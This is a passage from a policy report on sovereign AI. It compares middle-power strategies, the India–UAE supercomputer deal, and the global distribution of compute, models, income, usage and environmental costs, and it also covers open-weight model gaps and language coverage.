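The Tony Blair Institute similarly recommends that governments add up their demand and show it to suppliers, who will give priority to countries with large, coordinated markets. It describes a trilemma between control over AI, access to the best systems, and policies that fit together across government. A state that pursues one of these too hard gives up some of the other two. For example, a ministry that insists on domestic ownership may have to tell its hospitals to use a weaker model.

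Falling prices are a strong argument for this strategy, since users benefit from them without paying to train models. Deployment is also the strategy most likely to improve tax offices and health services directly, whereas much of the expertise from a joint frontier project would stay inside the company.

But successful deployment makes a cutoff more expensive. In the earlier insurance example, a modest fallback was worth buying if the yearly chance of a cutoff was above 5 per cent. If wider use of AI doubled the possible loss, that threshold would fall to 2.5 per cent. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that health care and national security need some domestic computing. A government that follows the institute's advice on adoption will therefore need to expand that capacity as its services come to rely on AI.

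### Bargaining for access

In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht says middle powers should build data centres quickly and offer them to American companies in return for access to models. He prefers this near-term strategy to the $500 billion project. The United States would keep building the best models, and its partners would contribute manufacturing, components and computing.

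Such a deal gives the customer something to withhold. An American company that serves its customers from Norway needs Norwegian electricity, so it has a reason to lobby against cutting off Norway's access. Yet *The Moonshot* also says that economic incentives don't truly bind the current American administration. Both positions can hold if a deal makes a cutoff less likely but still possible, in which case the customer still needs a fallback.

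Chatham House wants countries that align with a superpower to write down what each side owes the other and when either may suspend the arrangement. They should also keep enough experts to test foreign systems and to be able to leave the arrangement if the terms get worse. A promise of "continued access" would be much weaker than an agreement that required 60 days' notice of a suspension and exempted hospitals. Even that agreement would have limited value if American officials could override it on national security grounds, so a customer should ask what it would receive if they did.

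Hedging, or buying from several countries, reduces the need to trust any one supplier's promises. Japan combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models for government. Chatham House thinks hedging suits rich, technically skilled countries such as Japan and Singapore, because it requires engineers who can make rival systems work together. Hedging may also make all the suppliers suspicious.

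### An Emirati supercomputer in India

*Managed interdependence* means choosing which foreign dependencies to accept and limiting the harm they can do. Joshi presents a supercomputer deal between India and the United Arab Emirates as a promising example. The two countries announced the deal in February 2026 and formalised it in May, when Narendra Modi visited Abu Dhabi. The planned machine would run at 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion calculations a second.

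| Role | Who has it | What it means for India |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Emirati investors | India saves money but owns less |
| Supplying | Cerebras, an American chip company | Parts and upgrades depend on American export policy |
| Building and operating | G42, with Cerebras and an Abu Dhabi university | Foreign staff may gain most of the experience |
| Governing | India | Data stay in the country, under Indian rules |

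G42 is reportedly planning a network of such facilities that it would build, own and operate for governments, with India as its first customer. If the Indian machine follows that model, India will control the data but not the equipment. The deal also lets a second foreign government interfere. American officials could already block the chips, and now the Emirates could use its ownership as leverage in a dispute.

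The arrangement still makes sense for India, which can put the money it saves into models and services in Indian languages. India would benefit more if the contract required G42 to train Indian operators and gave the government an option to buy the machine. India can also take the risk because its national AI programme already has 38,000 chips elsewhere. A country with no other large computer would be handing G42 and the American government control over nearly all its AI work.

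## Does sovereign AI spread capability or concentrate it?

The supercomputer that Emirati investors plan to build in India would give India more computing power, but much of the income would go to the Emirates and to the American chip company Cerebras. A single project can therefore spread AI capability by one measure and concentrate it by another. Compute, frontier models, AI use and income are distributed differently across countries, and national programmes mostly change where the compute is.

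### Who has the compute?

Analysts often say that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Woodward and Rogoyski use this figure, and the Tony Blair Institute puts it slightly higher. The 90 per cent figure matches Epoch AI's estimate that, in May 2025, the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China for 15 per cent.

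That estimate comes from a list of individual clusters. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, because companies report their machines unevenly. The researchers still think the national shares are broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

Epoch AI has since found a better method. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show where most of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of AI compute and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing, and reached 78 per cent of the compute countries acquired in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News's *US Takes Over 70 Per Cent of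 Global AI Compute* (2026).

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clusters that researchers could identify, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 90% |
| AI chips delivered since 2022, by performance | 72% | About 10% | About 82% |
| "Global computing capacity", September 2026 | 46% | 21% | 67% |

The last row comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whom Li (2026) quotes in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. Wu's total probably includes ordinary computers as well as AI chips, which would explain why the rest of the world has a much larger share in that row. Forecasts almost certainly use different totals too. Wu expects China to have 30 per cent of global computing capacity by 2030, while *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (IANS, 2026) reports that the American Treasury secretary,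 Scott Bessent, expects the United States to have 80 per cent by 2028.

Measures of AI capacity can differ even when they cover only chips. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the performance, so the average chip in China does about half as much work as the average chip elsewhere. Smuggling also makes the count uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

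The country where compute is located may also differ from the country whose companies own it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of those chips are abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and found that American companies run 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. The owner of a chip may not be its user either, because most frontier developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, all three countries have some claim to the same compute.

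By any of these counts, most national programmes are tiny. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives figures that imply a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. If we count each of the 38,000 chips in India's national programme as one H100, the programme has less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute, in a country with more than a sixth of the world's people.

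### Countries that can train models, run them, or do neither

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), a study by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, maps where companies can rent AI chips from nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. It examines where the data centres are and which countries their owners and chip vendors come from. The researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, spread over 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

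Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, describes the names researchers have given to the resulting groups.

| Group | Countries | What the local cloud is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 24 | Training models and running them |
| Compute South | 9 | Mainly running models |
| Compute Desert | About 160 | Neither |

The census covers commercial clouds, so it leaves out computers that governments own, such as the national supercomputer on which Switzerland trained Apertus. A company in a country without AI chips can also rent them abroad, so a Compute Desert still has some access to AI. But its government lacks chips under its own jurisdiction that it could keep using if a foreign supplier cut it off.

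A country can also do well on location but badly on the other two questions. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Google's and Amazon's chips supply much of the rest. Almost every country in the Compute North therefore depends on American chip designs.

### Models and income

Frontier models are less widely distributed than chips. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The highest estimate was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 940 septillion calculations, nearly 400 times what SK Telecom planned to use on its first model for South Korea's national competition. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* adds up the estimates by country, and the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

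Both sets of figures come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lacks compute estimates for about half of its models, including many of the newest leading ones. More training compute also doesn't always produce a better model. The figures are therefore good evidence that few countries attempt very large training runs, but weaker evidence of how far behind the other countries are.

The best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of the Chinese firms give their models away and earn money indirectly through cloud services and advertising, so the comparison may understate what AI is worth to them.

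Asia earns much more from hardware. The insurer Allianz Trade valued world exports of AI-enabling goods at $3.8 trillion in 2025, with Asia accounting for 65 per cent (Cueto, 2026, *US AI imports surge, report finds*). These goods include semiconductors and many kinds of computing equipment. Export figures measure sales, not profits, so a factory that assembles a foreign company's chips can export a great deal but keep little of the revenue.

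*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how much a country's ownership in the AI supply chain can differ from its production. It divides the chain into 137 positions. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of these, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but four are on Vietnamese territory, including chip assembly and testing. Vietnam gets jobs and perhaps skills from the foreign-owned factories, while most of the profit probably goes to the owners.

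Governments with cheap electricity sometimes hope to earn money by selling compute abroad. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost of compute and have a world price, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. A country that can produce compute 15 per cent more cheaply than Germany soon loses that advantage if lenders charge it more because they don't trust its courts, and customers want a discount because they don't trust its data laws. Lokshin concludes that most would-be exporters need credible institutions more than cheaper power, which suggests that, at least in this market, states need capacity before they can earn income from AI.

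### Who uses AI?

AI use can spread much faster than compute, because a person with a phone can use a model that runs on another continent. This also makes use harder to measure by country. One possible measure is the number of tokens that AI systems process. Li reports that China Telecom's research institute predicts China will consume 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026. That is nearly 200,000 tokens a day for every person in the country, far more than anyone could read, so software must account for most of them. A high total could therefore come from a few companies running many agents while most people use AI very little.

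People need internet access to use an online chatbot, and only 44.5 per cent of people in Bangladesh have it, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. Mobile broadband there averages 9.2 megabits a second, against 64.2 worldwide, and the paper puts digital literacy at 8 per cent. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. A national language model would do little for most of these people unless their governments also paid for power, connections and training.

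### What national programmes change

Sovereign AI began as a project of rich states, but poorer ones have joined quickly. CNAS found 16 governments with sovereign AI projects in 2023, mostly in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. By mid-2026 it counted 67 countries, ten of which had joined that year. Five are in Asia and the Pacific (Nepal, Pakistan, Cambodia, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea), three in Latin America and the Caribbean (Uruguay, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic) and two in Africa (Ghana and Egypt). CNAS describes all ten as lower- or middle-income economies, although the World Bank has long classed Uruguay as high-income. Ghana and South Africa launched the first computing projects in sub-Saharan Africa recorded in CNAS's index.

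Newcomers are starting small, while earlier entrants keep adding projects. Countries already in the index launched about 70 per cent of the new projects in early 2026, leaving roughly a dozen for newcomers. A few governments also account for most of the money. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates agreed in May 2025 on a plan to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Each year's imports would be thirteen times India's entire national stock.

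Programmes also compete for scarce chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) explains that manufacturers can't keep up with demand and need years to add capacity. Until they do, a government that buys 10,000 chips takes them from another buyer. The purchase spreads compute a little if that buyer was a large American cloud company, but it may concentrate compute further if the buyer was a university in a poorer country. Either way, the extra demand helps keep prices high, and the chip designer, usually Nvidia, earns more.

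Over several years, higher prices should lead to more factories and more chips for everyone. But a single purchase loses its value quickly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grows at that rate, a country that starts with a share $s$ and buys nothing more has

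$$s(t) = \frac{s}{2.5^t}$$

after $t$ years. A country with 1 per cent of the world's compute falls to 0.4 per cent after one year and 0.16 per cent after two, even if every chip still works. To hold its share, its government would have to keep raising its AI budget at a rate few parliaments would accept, though falling chip costs would help.

National programmes are therefore spreading some capability to more countries without reducing the lead of the largest. Most of the money they spend on hardware still goes to American and Asian suppliers. Egan openly recommends a similar outcome, in which the most powerful compute stays in the United States and its closest allies while American firms supply "subfrontier" compute to other partners.

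### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models spread capability more effectively than chip purchases do, because anyone can copy them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and Egan judges the two models to be about equal in performance. Egan expects capabilities to keep spreading this way because later developers can follow methods others have already found. But the leader still needs more compute for each new advance, so followers can keep improving without ever catching up.

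The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared the hacking abilities of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 and leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated company network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
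| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the set of 41 flaws, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers of those models would get less help with an attack than their scores imply.

A government could use Kimi K3 to look for common weaknesses in its own networks, but the model might miss flaws that an attacker with a better one would find. Having a weaker model matters much less for work without an opponent, such as summarising documents.

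Poorer countries are already building on open-weight models. CNAS finds models from Alibaba's Qwen family in national projects in Egypt, Uganda and Thailand, as well as in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. These governments didn't have to pay for the expensive training. They still need chips to run the models, and the largest models need the most chips, so countries with little compute benefit least from the most capable open models.

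### Languages that large models serve poorly

A model learns a language from text, and the internet has far more English than Khmer or Twi. The software that splits text into tokens also often works worse in languages with less text online, where it may cut a word into many small pieces. This makes the same question slower and more expensive to answer. National programmes have a good reason to work on this problem, since large companies may not find it profitable.

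There is still little measured evidence that national models do better. Upstage's model matched a much larger Chinese one on Korean office work, but the company reported the result itself, and Korean has plenty of text online. CNAS reports that Ticino's fine-tuned version of Apertus beats a general model at translation, but gives no scores. We can't infer much from either case about languages with hardly any written text.

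For those languages, governments would probably do more good by collecting text and recordings than by buying chips, but they are mostly buying chips instead. Only 5 per cent of the new projects in early 2026 were for data, and only one in five governments in the CNAS index backs a project with an explicit data component. Public archives and radio recordings would also help foreign developers improve their models, so speakers of the language could benefit even if the national model failed.

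Models for neglected languages don't have to be large. India trained two Sarvam models on 4,096 chips for roughly $30 million, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. InkubaLM, from the African company Lelapa AI, has only 400 million parameters and can run on a smartphone.

### Water, electricity and emissions

Data centres have local costs wherever their owners and customers live. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates these costs for an imaginary cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in four countries. The chips and their servers draw 1.31 megawatts. In the Emirates, evaporative cooling is assumed to take 3 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour the servers use, so the cluster would need

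$$1{,}310 \text{ kW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times 3 \text{ litres} \approx 34 \text{ million litres}$$

a year, enough for the daily needs of about 940 people. For emissions, the paper adds 80 per cent to the servers' electricity to cover cooling and other equipment, then multiplies by the average emissions of the national grid.

| Country | Water per year, million litres | Carbon dioxide per year, tonnes |
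|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

These are rough estimates for a hypothetical cluster, and the emissions figures are more reliable than the water figures. Kenya's grid is much cleaner than the others because most of its power comes from geothermal, hydroelectric and wind sources. But its water figure implies only 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, below the 1.8 to 3 litres the paper gives for evaporative cooling, so some of Kenya's apparent advantage in water comes from an assumption.

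Water use depends more on the cooling method than on the country. Immersing the servers in a special liquid would cut the hypothetical Emirati cluster's water use by 98 per cent, to 0.57 million litres a year. The planned Abu Dhabi campus may eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about 2,100 times as much power as that cluster. At the same rates, the campus would need more than 70 billion litres a year with evaporative cooling but about 1.2 billion with immersion.

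Running the same work in Sweden would produce about 412 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a thirty-fifth of the figure for Bangladesh. Bangladesh could therefore reduce emissions by renting Swedish compute, but it would lose the protection that domestic machines offer if foreign access is cut off. The paper calls this kind of conflict a trilemma, in which no country can have the most sovereignty, the least environmental harm and affordable resources for its citizens at once. Four cases can't prove that rule, and better cooling already eases the conflict over water. The conflict over electricity is harder to avoid where the grid can't meet existing demand.

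Fine-tuning would avoid most of these costs. The paper estimates that adapting a model on eight chips for a week takes 1.7 megawatt-hours, about one forty-thousandth of the electricity for a frontier training run on 25,000 chips. The comparison favors fine-tuning a little because it leaves out the electricity another developer already used to train the original model. But not having to supply that electricity is a good reason for a poor country with an unreliable grid to use an existing model.

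### Inequality within countries

A country can gain a larger share of the world's AI while most of its people gain nothing. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but five companies own much of it, and CNAS warns that rising chip costs could price out scientists and other researchers. Counting compute by country treats a chip at a public university and one at Meta as the same gain for Americans.

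People in poorer countries may never use the data centres that compete with them for electricity and water. A $300 million American government investment in Africa Data Centres created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs. Banks and start-ups may benefit from faster local computing, but families without electricity could have used the same power. In India, data centres draw water from river basins that farmers also use for irrigation. The country's data centres consumed about 150 billion litres in 2024, and the total could double by 2030.

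Bangladesh's draft AI policy for 2026 to 2030 calls for buying AI chips centrally for government agencies, but it doesn't specify where the data centres should go or how the grid will supply them. More than a fifth of the country floods in an average year, and power rationing is common. If the government gives data centres priority during shortages, other users will have less electricity, including people who can't use the new services because they have no internet connection.

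Governments can reach more of these people with simpler tools. A small model on a clinic's tablet keeps working during a power cut, and a text-message service works on a basic phone. A village nurse could use either without waiting for Bangladesh to build a data centre, though neither would move the country out of the Compute Desert.
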